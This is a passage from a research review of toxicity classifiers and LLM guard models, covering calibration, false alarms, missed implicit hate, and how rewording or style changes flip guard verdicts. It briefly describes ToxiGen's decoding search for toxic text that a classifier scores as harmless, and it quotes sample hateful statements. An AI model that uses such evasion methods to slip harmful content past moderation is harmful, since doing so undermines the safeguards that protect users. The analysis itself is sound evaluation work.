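*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of confidence. Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on 20,000 others. Overall ECE was only 0.013. But a random toxic comment that mentioned no group scored above a random harmless comment about white people only 78% of the time, while a random toxic comment about white people scored above a random harmless comment that mentioned no group 95% of the time. Mentioning white people therefore seems to raise a comment's score whether or not the comment is toxic.

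Surana reports an ECE between 0.039 and 0.144 for comments that mention one of eight identity groups, compared with 0.010 for comments that mention none, and concludes that the model is overconfident about all eight. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence and tends to be higher on small samples. If a calibrated classifier makes ten predictions at 0.9, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.07 by chance alone. The highest ECE comes from 83 comments about Jewish people, while the comparison group has 18,217.

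The share of harmless comments with a toxicity score above 0.9 is easier to interpret. Surana compared standard training with two methods meant to make a classifier fairer. Reweighting gives rare groups more influence on the loss, and Group DRO shifts emphasis to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Group mentioned | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
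| Muslims | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.0% | 6.4% | 3.2% |

With standard training, confident false alarms were rare in all three groups. The fairness methods made them much more common, although they are intended to protect harmless comments that mention a group and did help the classifier rank these below toxic ones. Judging by the percentages, there were about 183 harmless comments about white people. A platform that deletes comments scoring above 0.9 would have wrongly deleted one of them after standard training and 19 after reweighting, though these counts are small. The score of one of Surana's examples, "His skin is white like the Clintons", went from 0.91 to 0.99.

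Surana then let each classifier abstain on its least confident predictions. With standard training, abstaining on 30% of comments cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. But the error rate on comments about white people, which had been 20 percentage points higher than on comments that mention no group, was still 11 points higher. With Group DRO, the error rate rose as the classifier abstained more, because its confidence no longer indicated which answers were right.

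Surana attributes the errors that remain after abstention on comments about white people to confidently wrong predictions, and gives harmless comments as examples. But if only one harmless comment in that group scored above 0.9, many of these errors may be toxic comments with very low scores. Even with abstention, the classifier might then miss abuse of this group more often than it causes harmless comments to be deleted.

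The results above all come from the platform that supplied the training data. When Surana tested the standard classifier on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, the chance that a random harmful post scored above a random harmless one fell from 0.94 to 0.56, barely better than guessing. He counted posts as harmful only if annotators had voted them hate speech, so some of this drop could reflect a narrower definition of harm rather than the change in style.

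### Biased labels or a failure to generalise

Some of these false alarms may come from labelling errors in the training data rather than a failure to generalise. If annotators marked harmless tweets as offensive, a classifier that flags similar tweets has learned the task as it was labelled.

This objection is strongest for dialect. In Sap and colleagues' 2019 study, annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they had been told its likely dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises that study and a second one from 2022, which found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

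Biased labels also distort the measurement of calibration. Suppose annotators who see only the text call 300 of 1,000 tweets offensive, while annotators who also know the dialect call only 200 offensive. A classifier with an average score of 0.30 matches the first set of labels but is 0.10 too high for the second. Training on more labels from the first group would not correct this error, and testing on them would not reveal it, but new labels from people who know the dialect could serve both purposes.

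The objection is weaker for identity terms in Civil Comments. Surana's training and test labels come from the same rating process, and the raters had judged the comment about the Clintons harmless, so the classifier's score of 0.91 contradicts the kind of label it learned from. The error probably comes from a shortcut that the classifier would also use on any other platform. It isn't a failure to adapt to a new register, because the training and test comments come from the same platform.

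The 2024 and 2026 results suggest different causes for false alarms on quotations. GPT-4's false alarms were more common where it had failed to recognise a mention, which suggests that it misread the text. MiniMax often recognised the quotation and flagged it anyway, which looks more like a stricter rule about what counts as hateful, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

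Wang and Song found a clearer case of differing rules in 26 texts that all four models got wrong. That is about ten times as many as they would expect if the models' errors were independent. Of these texts, 24 contained abuse of an individual or an unprotected group, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck counts such texts as non-hateful because its definition covers only protected groups, but the 24 flags would be correct for a platform that bans all personal abuse.

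## Harmful text passed as harmless

A classifier trained on reader comments mostly learns to recognise insults. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) describes 97,320 comments from Civil Comments. Of the 7,671 toxic ones, 5,769 were insults, 664 attacked people for their identity and 224 were threats. One of the insults reads, "What fools these Progressive Statist Mutts are." A post that calmly argues that some ethnic group is unfit to vote contains no such language, so the classifier labels it harmless with high confidence.

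Suppose insults and similar cues appear in 90% of the toxic comments in this collection and 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 767 toxic comments and about 85,200 harmless ones without a cue, so a calibrated classifier would call each one harmless with a confidence of 0.99. On a new forum, 380 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and only 30% of those contain a cue. The classifier passes the other 266 hateful posts with the same confidence, although only 69% of the forum's posts without a cue are harmless. Training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments would lower the confidence only to 0.90.

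Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) point out in *PEACE* that strict moderation may lead people to express hate more subtly, for example through sarcasm. Hateful posts on a strict platform would then contain fewer of the words that a detector trained on a lenient platform relies on.

### The BOSS toxicity tests

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark that tests models on data unlike their training data. For toxicity, models are trained on Civil Comments and tested on three other datasets. BERT's drop from 88.46% to an average of 53.88%, mentioned at the start, comes from these tests. O'Brien and colleagues also tested T5-Large, which fell from 90.57% to 58.83%.

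The test sets differ from Civil Comments in different ways. AdvCivil contains comments from Civil Comments that an automated attack altered with typos and distracting sentences. Three annotators then removed comments that had become meaningless or no longer fit their label. AdvCivil therefore tests a classifier's resistance to evasion more than its handling of a change in register.

Implicit Hate is a collection of 8,189 hateful tweets and 13,291 non-hateful ones. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) reports that 96.8% of the texts in the full collection contain no profanity, slurs or swear words.

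ToxiGen is Hartvigsen and colleagues' own collection of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half harmless. They gathered 20 to 50 example sentences of each kind for each group and had GPT-3, a large language model, write more like them. One toxic statement that existing classifiers passed says that members of a group have "been bred to be good at sports". For 14,174 of the statements, the researchers also steered the writing against a classifier. As GPT-3 produced a toxic statement, they scored each possible next word by

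$$0.5 \log p_{\text{GPT-3}}(\text{word}) + 0.5 \log p_{\text{classifier}}(\text{harmless})$$

and kept the highest-scoring continuations. This amounts to a search for fluent toxic text that the classifier confidently calls harmless. In a check of part of the collection, human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples as hate speech.

### How many errors are misses

We can't tell from BERT's average accuracy of 53.88% how many of its errors were misses, meaning toxic texts passed as harmless. For T5-Large, Yuan and colleagues give the accuracy on each set, and combining this with O'Brien and colleagues' label counts narrows down how many toxic texts it could have missed. Every error is either a miss or a false alarm, so we can calculate the number of misses if we assume a false-alarm rate. The last two columns show the share of toxic texts T5-Large would have missed if it had flagged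 12% or 30% of the harmless ones.

| Test set | Toxic share | T5 accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "harmless" | Missed, 12% false alarms | Missed, 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 8% | 87.2% | 92.0% | 23% | impossible |
| AdvCivil | 82% | 57.5% | 18.4% | 49% | 45% |
| ToxiGen | 42% | 68.8% | 57.6% | 57% | 33% |
| Implicit Hate | 38% | 63.8% | 61.9% | 76% | 46% |

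T5 plausibly flagged 12% of the harmless comments in Civil Comments, which would mean that it caught 77% of the toxic ones. If it flagged the same share of harmless tweets in Implicit Hate, it missed three-quarters of the hateful ones. The previous section gave several reasons to expect a higher rate on the new sets, which would mean fewer misses. But even at 30%, T5 would have missed nearly half of the hateful tweets.

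These estimates are rough. Yuan and colleagues' paper reports 57.5% on AdvCivil for the fine-tuned small model, but also 50.7% for what appears to be the same model. O'Brien and colleagues' T5 averaged about 4.5 points lower across the three sets than the T5 in the table. They also found that rewriting the texts in the training style raised BERT's average to 61%, but helped only on harmless texts.

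Comparing accuracy with the toxic share can show when a model gives almost everything the same label. On all four sets, LLaMA-7B, a language model that Yuan and colleagues prompted with examples from Civil Comments, scored within 2.5 points of what it would have got by always answering "harmless". It labelled only 166 of the 824 AdvCivil comments correctly, so it missed at least three-quarters of the toxic ones. T0-3B, another prompted model, scored close to what it would have got by calling everything toxic. It still averaged 54.5% on the three new sets, slightly more than O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT.

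The same arithmetic weakens one of Yuan and colleagues' conclusions. They varied model size, training time and the amount of training data, and found that accuracy on AdvCivil fell as accuracy on Civil Comments rose. They suggest that the better models relied more on shortcuts, which the attack had removed. But a model that went from labelling every comment toxic to labelling every comment harmless would rise from 8% to 92% accuracy on Civil Comments and fall from 82% to 18% on AdvCivil, without learning any shortcut. Measuring recall on the toxic comments at a fixed false-alarm rate would separate the two explanations.

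### Tweets that contain the cues

Yuan and colleagues considered seven collections for testing and preferred those on which T5 did worst, so the BOSS averages overstate how far scores typically fall when the platform changes. T5 scored 85.0% on OLID, a collection of tweets labelled as offensive or not, only 2 points below its score on Civil Comments. On Implicit Hate, which also consists of tweets, it scored 23 points lower than on Civil Comments. The change of platform can't explain the gap between the two tweet collections, though they may also differ in their share of harmful tweets.

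Results on HSOL, a third collection of tweets, suggest that cues matter more than general similarity. Yuan and colleagues compared the collections' average sentence vectors and found HSOL the least similar to Civil Comments, but T5 still scored 76.0% on it, 12 points more than on Implicit Hate. HSOL's creators searched for tweets with known toxic words and phrases, so it is full of the words a toxicity classifier learns.

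Yuan and colleagues also removed usernames, emojis, hashtags and links from all the toxicity data, so unfamiliar hashtags can't have caused the drop on Implicit Hate. But a classifier might do worse on tweets in their original form.

A classifier can score well on accuracy and still miss harmful posts, as one of the rejected sets shows. T5 scored 80.4% on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Yuan and colleagues dropped the set as the least challenging of the final four. Jaf and Barakat (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, count 1,437 hateful posts among the 10,944 in this collection, so labeling every post harmless would give an accuracy of about 87%.

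### Hate speech on other platforms

Sheth and colleagues trained hate speech detectors on each of five collections and tested them on all five. One of the detectors was HateBERT, a version of BERT with further training on about 1.5 million messages from banned Reddit communities, which they fine-tuned on each collection in turn. Its macro-F1 scores were:

| Training platform | Same platform | Other platforms |
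|---|---|---|
| Gab | 0.84 | 0.61 to 0.74 |
| Reddit | 0.88 | 0.42 to 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.73 |
| Facebook | 0.78 | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| Twitter, Reddit and YouTube | 0.96 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

The two lowest scores come from tests on Facebook comments about migrants and LGBT people, where 36% of the comments are hateful. Flipping a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 0.49 on these comments, and calling them all harmless would give 0.39. The detector trained on Reddit scored 0.42, worse than a coin flip, so it probably gave most of the comments the same label. We can't tell from macro-F1 which label it was.

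Sheth and colleagues examined how their own detector, also called PEACE, handled different types of hateful Facebook comments. Any error on a hateful comment is a miss, so this comparison avoids the problem with accuracy. PEACE missed offensive comments more often than violent ones. One of their violent examples is "Quick Bomb it.", while an offensive one asks whether terrorists are hiding among migrants and answers "Likely." They attribute the difference to how openly the hate is expressed.

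PEACE may show a larger difference than an ordinary fine-tuned classifier because it uses two additional networks to direct its attention to words that signal sentiment or aggression. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that these signals are hard to use when hate is implicit. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that implicitly toxic statements are sometimes positive in sentiment, like the one about sports.

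*Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) suggests that general collections still contain useful evidence of implicit hate, and proposes several ways to adapt them for training. Models trained on two general collections, each adapted with the method that worked best for it, had higher average recall on two implicit hate test sets than a model trained on the Implicit Hate dataset, but they may also have raised more false alarms. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) compares several training methods for BERT and HateBERT with ordinary fine-tuning.

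### Why reviewing uncertain posts recovers little

Many moderation systems delete posts with high scores, publish those with low scores and send the rest to people. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 harmful posts, and the classifier scores them as follows:

| Score for "harmful" | Harmful posts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 550 | Delete |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 50 | Review |
| Below 0.3 | 400 | Publish |

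Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, they catch at most 50 more harmful posts, which raises the share removed from 55% to 60%. Once they have read every post in the middle band, hiring more reviewers for it doesn't help. Extending the band down to 0.1 helps only if some of the 400 missed posts score between 0.1 and 0.3. If they all score below 0.05, the reviewers would only read more harmless posts.

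Reviewing the published posts is possible but inefficient. If 97,000 harmless posts also score below 0.3, only about one in 244 posts in that band is harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about four harmful posts, enough to show that the classifier misses some harm but not to measure how much. If reviewers found four, the number of harmful posts in the band could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 1,000.

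Calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. In this example, 0.4% of the posts that score below 0.3 are harmful. If the average score in that band is 0.004, the band adds nothing to the ECE, even though the classifier passes two-fifths of the harmful posts.

The numbers above are invented, but Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, give some evidence about real scores. They fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on Civil Comments and compared its confidence on familiar comments with its confidence on ToxiGen. When the confidence threshold was set so that 95% of the familiar comments passed, 93% of the ToxiGen statements also passed. A team using this threshold would send 5% of familiar comments to human reviewers, but only about 7% of ToxiGen statements.

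Abbas and colleagues' comparison includes both correct and wrong answers. Only 7% of all statements fell below the threshold, so if Llama-2 misclassified 31% of the statements, as T5 did, at least three-quarters of its errors would have met the threshold. This is only an indication of how many misses a review would not catch, because Llama-2 might have been more accurate than T5 and some of these errors would be false alarms.

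### Differing definitions of harm

Some of the measured misses may be disagreements about what counts as harmful. Civil Comments labels a comment toxic if its toxicity score, based on human ratings, is at least 0.5, and most of its toxic comments are insults. Under a definition like HateCheck's, the insult to progressives quoted above would be harmless, while a politely phrased stereotype might be hateful even if the Civil Comments raters would not have rated it toxic.

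Researchers also convert the original labels into two categories in different ways. Yuan and colleagues count tweets that HSOL labels "offensive but not hate speech" as toxic, whereas Jaf and Barakat discard texts with ambiguous labels such as "abusive" because they may not be hateful. Sheth and colleagues and Jaf and Barakat both use a collection of posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube published in 2020, but 57% of the texts are hateful in Sheth and colleagues' version and 36% in Jaf and Barakat's. The two versions contain different numbers of texts, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

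With implicit hate, the conversion can even reverse a label. Yuan and colleagues merge explicit and implicit hate into one toxic class. The implicit hate test sets used in *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets* put explicit harm in the negative class, so when a general detector correctly recognises a threat, the result counts as a false alarm. The paper therefore evaluates such detectors by recall. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports precision and recall alongside accuracy, and warns that accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common. Recall doesn't penalise flagging explicit harm, but it also doesn't measure whether the texts labelled as implicit hate meet the definition that the classifier learned.

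Yuan and colleagues' results for larger models suggest that definitions matter more for Implicit Hate than for ToxiGen. Two OpenAI models, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 76% and 77% on ToxiGen but between 53% and 62% on Implicit Hate, no better than always answering "harmless". If narrow training were the only cause of T5's errors, these more broadly trained models should have done better on both sets. Their low scores on Implicit Hate could reflect unusual labels, though some of the tweets may be hard to understand without context.

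Sheth and colleagues reduced the effect of definitions by changing the subject of the Facebook comments while keeping the platform and the labelling rules the same. HateBERT scored 0.74 when trained on comments about migrants and tested on comments about LGBT people, and 0.66 the other way round. When trained on other platforms, it scored between 0.42 and 0.71 on the Facebook comments. This suggests that changing platform often lowers the score more than changing subject does, but style and labels both change with the platform, so their effects can't be separated.

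Hartvigsen and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence that some misses are real. Fine-tuning existing classifiers on ToxiGen improved their performance on three collections of human-written text, including Implicit Hate, by 7% to 19%. ToxiGen's machine-written statements and the human-written texts were labeled separately, so a gain on all three collections suggests the classifiers had lacked cues that several definitions of toxicity share. Since ToxiGen contains about as many harmless as toxic statements about each minority group, the classifiers could not have learned its labels just by flagging every mention of one.

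A more direct test would have people answer the Civil Comments rating questions about hateful tweets that a Civil Comments classifier had passed, without seeing the original labels. If the raters called 60 of 100 such tweets toxic, the classifier would have missed those 60 by its own definition, and the other 40 would come from the difference between the two sets of labels.

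## Language models fine-tuned as moderators

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a post, a prompt or another model's reply is harmful. They now do much of the work of the smaller classifiers described so far. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that many of them are also overconfident when the style of the text changes, even though having billions of parameters and far more pretraining than BERT might help them handle unfamiliar writing. The degree of overconfidence varies greatly between guards and between data sets.

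### How a verdict becomes a probability

Most guard models have no separate layer with one row per label. The model reads its instructions and the text, then generates its verdict as the next token, such as "safe" or "unsafe". At that point it has a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for moderation models, takes the probabilities of the two verdict tokens and rescales them to add up to one:

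$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_u - z_s)}}$$

A language model fine-tuned as a moderator chooses between two verdict tokens, so its output works like a two-label softmax. Fine-tuning on the correct token with the usual loss pushes the two logits apart, as it does in BERT.

The rescaling can also hide a warning sign, which is a high total probability on tokens that are not verdicts. Suppose that for a very odd text, a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" 0.01, with the remaining 0.69 spread over other tokens. The rescaled probability of "unsafe" is 0.97, the same as if the guard had given "unsafe" 0.97 and "safe" 0.03 before rescaling.

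The result may also depend on which tokens stand for the labels. Hu asked general-purpose models, without fine-tuning them, to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to pass it. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in one set. When Hu swapped the letters, it flagged 33% of the same prompts. Guard models may be less sensitive to the choice of tokens because they learn a fixed pair of verdict words, but Hu did not test them.

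### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guards write out their reasoning first. The verdict token then follows text that usually contains the conclusion already. If the last line of reasoning is that a reply helps someone build a weapon, "harmful" is almost certain to come next, however doubtful the earlier steps were. With c for the reasoning, x for the text and y for the verdict,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c)$$

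but a single run gives only p(y|x, c) for the reasoning it happened to write. If 70 of 100 runs would end in "harmful" and 30 in "harmless", the left-hand side is 0.70, yet each run gives a score near one or zero.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of the verdict scores of GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a reasoning guard for text and images, were at zero or one. When limited to false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. This can happen when many replies have the same score. For example, a guard might give a score of 1 to 800 of 1,000 harmful replies and 80 of 1,000 harmless ones. No threshold can separate these tied replies, so a team that can accept only ten false alarms has to flag a random eighth of them. That catches about 100 harmful replies instead of 800.

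Two runs of the guard on the same input gave different verdicts in only 2.5% of cases for text and 7.8% for images, so averaging several runs would probably recover few of the missing middle values. The guard's F1 on text replies was 0.79, so unless harmful replies were rare, it probably repeats most of its errors on every run.

Na compared this guard with ResponseGuard, Na's own model, which gives a score without reasoning and had an ECE of 0.043. Na reports no ECE for the reasoning guard, but ECE is close to the error rate when nearly every score is zero or one. The two guards also have different base models and training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It uses whole data sets and doesn't test a change of style.

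Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Hu tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a general-purpose model that reasons before it answers, and read its probability from the answer token. The model was right 81.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.109. Its average confidence was therefore at most about 0.92, so its scores can't nearly all have been at the extremes. Llama-3.1-8B, the model it derives from, answered without reasoning and did much worse, with 53.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.368.

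### Guards and general-purpose models on the same texts

In 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* examined nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found them overconfident. Calibration was also poor on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and on replies from different language models. Replies from different models vary in content as well as style.

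Hu's 2026 results show that the problem persists, with large differences between guards. The benchmark contains about 200 texts from each of seven existing safety data sets. Hu tested four guards built by others on six of these sets and compared them with six general-purpose models. Half the texts are harmful, so the overall error rate is the average of the first two columns.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | All errors | ECE |
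|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 26% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 20% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 12% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 27% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 18% | 0.076 |

All four guards have a lower ECE than the general-purpose average. For Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, this seems to be mostly because they make fewer errors, not because they are less confident when they are wrong. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and the ECE of each of these two guards is more than three-quarters of its error rate, about the same proportion as for the general-purpose models. Aegis is the exception, with an ECE less than half its error rate. WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlaps with one test set. On test sets without known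 overlap, the guards' ECE averaged 0.13.

In Hu's comparison, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma rarely flag harmless text but miss a third to a half of the harmful texts. Some of these misses are due to different definitions of harm, because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types. The data sets also range from single prompts to dialogues and statements about minority groups, so the comparison doesn't show how much a change in style alone worsens any guard's performance.

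Among the general-purpose models, a moderate overall ECE can hide confident misses. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.127, the lowest of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but missed 54% of harmful texts. Its ECE was 0.310 on harmful texts and 0.063 on harmless ones. Its confidence was also little help in finding errors, since keeping only the more confident half of its answers reduced the error rate from 32% to 25%. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE, 0.168, but the same step reduced its error rate from 17% to 8%.

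These differences are especially clear with implicit hate. In 2024, *Don't Go to Extremes* found that prompted language models were too quick to flag harmless statements about sensitive groups and topics. Their confidence scores stayed within a narrow range however difficult the data set was, so calibration depended mainly on accuracy. In Hu's tests on ToxiGen two years later, four of the six general-purpose models still had more false positives than false negatives, and Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94% of the harmless statements. OLMo flagged 1% of the harmless statements but missed 72% of the toxic ones, including "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." ECE on ToxiGen ranged from 0.117 to 0.410.

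### Errors above 0.9

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured confident errors as the share of all predictions that were wrong with confidence above 0.9. They compared their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with twelve others on seven data sets held out of its training. They plot the shares without listing them, and report that Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher than LLaDA-Guard's. The other most accurate guards, including WildGuard, had a higher share than LLaDA-Guard, a higher ECE or both.

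Their Brier scores put an upper limit on these shares. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of "unsafe" and the outcome, which is 1 for unsafe texts and 0 for safe ones. An error with confidence above 0.9 has a squared difference of at least 0.81, so the share of texts with such errors can't exceed the Brier score divided by 0.81.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Highest possible share of confident errors |
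|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 10% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 13% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 14% |

The true shares could be much lower. However, Llama Guard 4's average cross-entropy loss was 1.69, compared with 0.48 for both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which shows that some of its errors were extremely confident. If at most 16% of its predictions were confident errors, the average loss on these errors must have been more than 10, and a loss of 10 means a confidence of 0.99995 in the wrong answer. A few extreme scores could account for much of that average, but they can't be detected from the guard's ECE, which is lower than Qwen3Guard's.

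ECE also varied widely between the data sets behind these averages. WildGuard's ECE was 0.02 on one set of replies but 0.24 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". It flagged 23% of those prompts as harmful. Qwen3Guard's ECE ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. These comparisons are again between whole data sets, and PHTest contains no harmful prompts, so the share of each label changes along with the wording.

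In a more controlled test, Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The guards' task was to classify only the reply, but with the unsafe prompt, the share flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard apparently use a harmful prompt as evidence that the reply is unsafe, a shortcut based on context rather than style.

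LLaDA-Guard normally classifies a text by hiding some of its words and comparing how well it can restore them when the text is labeled "safe" and when it is labeled "unsafe". Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the model account for the whole text instead of a few telling words. With the same weights but an ordinary verdict token, the model's average F1 on five of the data sets fell from 0.86 to 0.79. Lek and colleagues don't compare ECE between these two versions, so it remains unclear whether the new method is what improved calibration.

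### A second model that predicts the guard's errors

Many commercial guardrails return a decision without a probability. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained a second model to estimate the probability that a guardrail's decision is right, given the text and the decision. They tested it on each of 13 data sets after training it on the other twelve. The three guardrails they tested were right only 58% to 69% of the time on average and missed about half of the harmful inputs.

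The second model's probabilities were poorly calibrated on the unfamiliar data sets. The best ECE was 0.206, from a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 judging the decisions of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. (The paper's text reports this result for Phi-4 with Granite Guardian, but its table gives 0.230 for that pair.) Assigning full confidence to every decision would have given 0.307. Phi-4 was better at ranking the decisions by how likely they were to be correct, with an error-detection AUROC of 0.781. The guardrail's accuracy was about 37 percentage points higher on the fifth of decisions that Phi-4 scored highest than on the fifth it scored lowest.

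These figures measure the second model's calibration, not the guardrail's. Faulkner and colleagues tested their own method, and the data sets differ in the kind of attack as well as in style. Still, a team can't assume that a separate fine-tuned model will correct a guardrail's overconfidence, because the second model may also be overconfident about unfamiliar text.

### The same reply in other words

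The closest test of style is *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which reworded replies while trying to keep their meaning. It tested six guard models from three families and trained each one further with the paper's own method. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, confidently classed "They should go back to their own country." as unsafe, giving it a 0.02 probability of being safe. It gave a probability of 0.50 to the more formal "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions.", which has much the same meaning.

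For the main test, a small language model wrote replies to ToxiGen prompts and then paraphrased them. Pinneri and Louizos counted a reply as flipped if at least one paraphrase scored on the other side of 0.5. They also made versions in Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate styles. The table gives the share of replies that flipped among those a guard had originally scored as safe with a probability of at least 0.75.

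| Guard | Ordinary paraphrases | New styles | New styles, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.3% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.8% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.1% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.8% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.6% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.5% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

The ordinary paraphrases are the control recommended earlier for such tests. They flipped fewer than one in a hundred of these replies, while the new styles flipped between one in sixteen and one in two, so rewording alone can't explain the effect. However, replies with more versions have more chances to flip, and moderation teams are unlikely to see anything like pirate talk. Legal language would be more relevant, but the results pool all four styles.

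Scores were much less stable for replies that a guard had confidently scored as unsafe. For between 36% and 75% of these replies, the guard scored at least one ordinary paraphrase as safe. There were probably few such replies, since the reported percentages include round values such as 50.00 and 75.00.

Some of these flips may be correct, because the paraphrases did not always keep the meaning. For example, "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90, but the second allows authorized people in. The same small model wrote and filtered the paraphrases. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but accepted only 6.5% of the pairs that were close enough.

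Refusals written and checked by people avoid this problem. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every refusal an average safety score of at least 0.95 across the prompts. But for at least one prompt, its score for the harmless reply "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" differed from its score for a standard refusal by 0.99, nearly the full range of the scale. Differences this large must have been rare, given the high averages.

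### What the further training changed

Pinneri and Louizos's training method needs no labels. It takes the guard's scores for all versions of a reply, uses them to choose one target score, and trains the guard to give every version that score. When they used the average as the target, flips became very rare, but partly because the guards moved towards scoring everything as safe, and accuracy fell. Their preferred rule picks a lower or higher target depending on which way the scores are skewed. It raised accuracy for five of the six guards on BeaverTails, a set of labelled replies.

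With this rule, confidently unsafe replies flipped less often in the new styles for all six guards, falling from 58% to 37% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the improvement carries over to unseen styles, but in the table above, confidently safe replies flipped more often for three guards. A team using one of those three might catch more harmful replies in new styles but also flag more harmless ones.

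The effect on calibration was just as mixed. ECE on BeaverTails fell from 0.283 to 0.185 for the smaller Llama Guard and from 0.256 to 0.183 for the larger one. It fell slightly for both ShieldGemma models but remained above 0.42. ECE rose for the two Granite Guardian models, which had the best calibration at the start, from 0.047 to 0.089 and from 0.087 to 0.127. These figures are for replies in their original wording. Pinneri and Louizos measured how often the new styles changed a guard's label, but not its ECE on the restyled replies.

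## Correcting the confidence score

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017, leaves the classifier as it is and changes only the probabilities it reports. It divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even split, and one below 1 sharpens them. An engineer finds and applies it in four steps:

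1. Fine-tune the classifier and freeze it.
2. Run it on labelled texts that it has not seen in training, and store the logits.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on those texts.
4. Divide the logits of every later text by this T before the softmax.

The third step takes little time, because it needs only the stored logits. Desai and Durrett simply searched for T in steps of 0.01. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to 1/T to zero shows what the best value achieves:

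$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k p_{i,k}(T)\, z_{i,k}$$

Fitting the temperature T makes the average logit of the correct labels equal to the average expected from the classifier's own probabilities. If the classifier is overconfident, the expected average is too high, so T has to rise above 1 until the two match. They match only for the texts used in the fit.

Temperature scaling never changes a predicted label. If the classifier chose label a, then z_a > z_b for every other label b. Since T is positive, z_a/T > z_b/T. Exponentiating both sides and dividing by the same positive sum preserves this order, so p_a(T) > p_b(T). The classifier therefore makes the same errors as before, so its accuracy doesn't change.

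### A temperature from the wrong register

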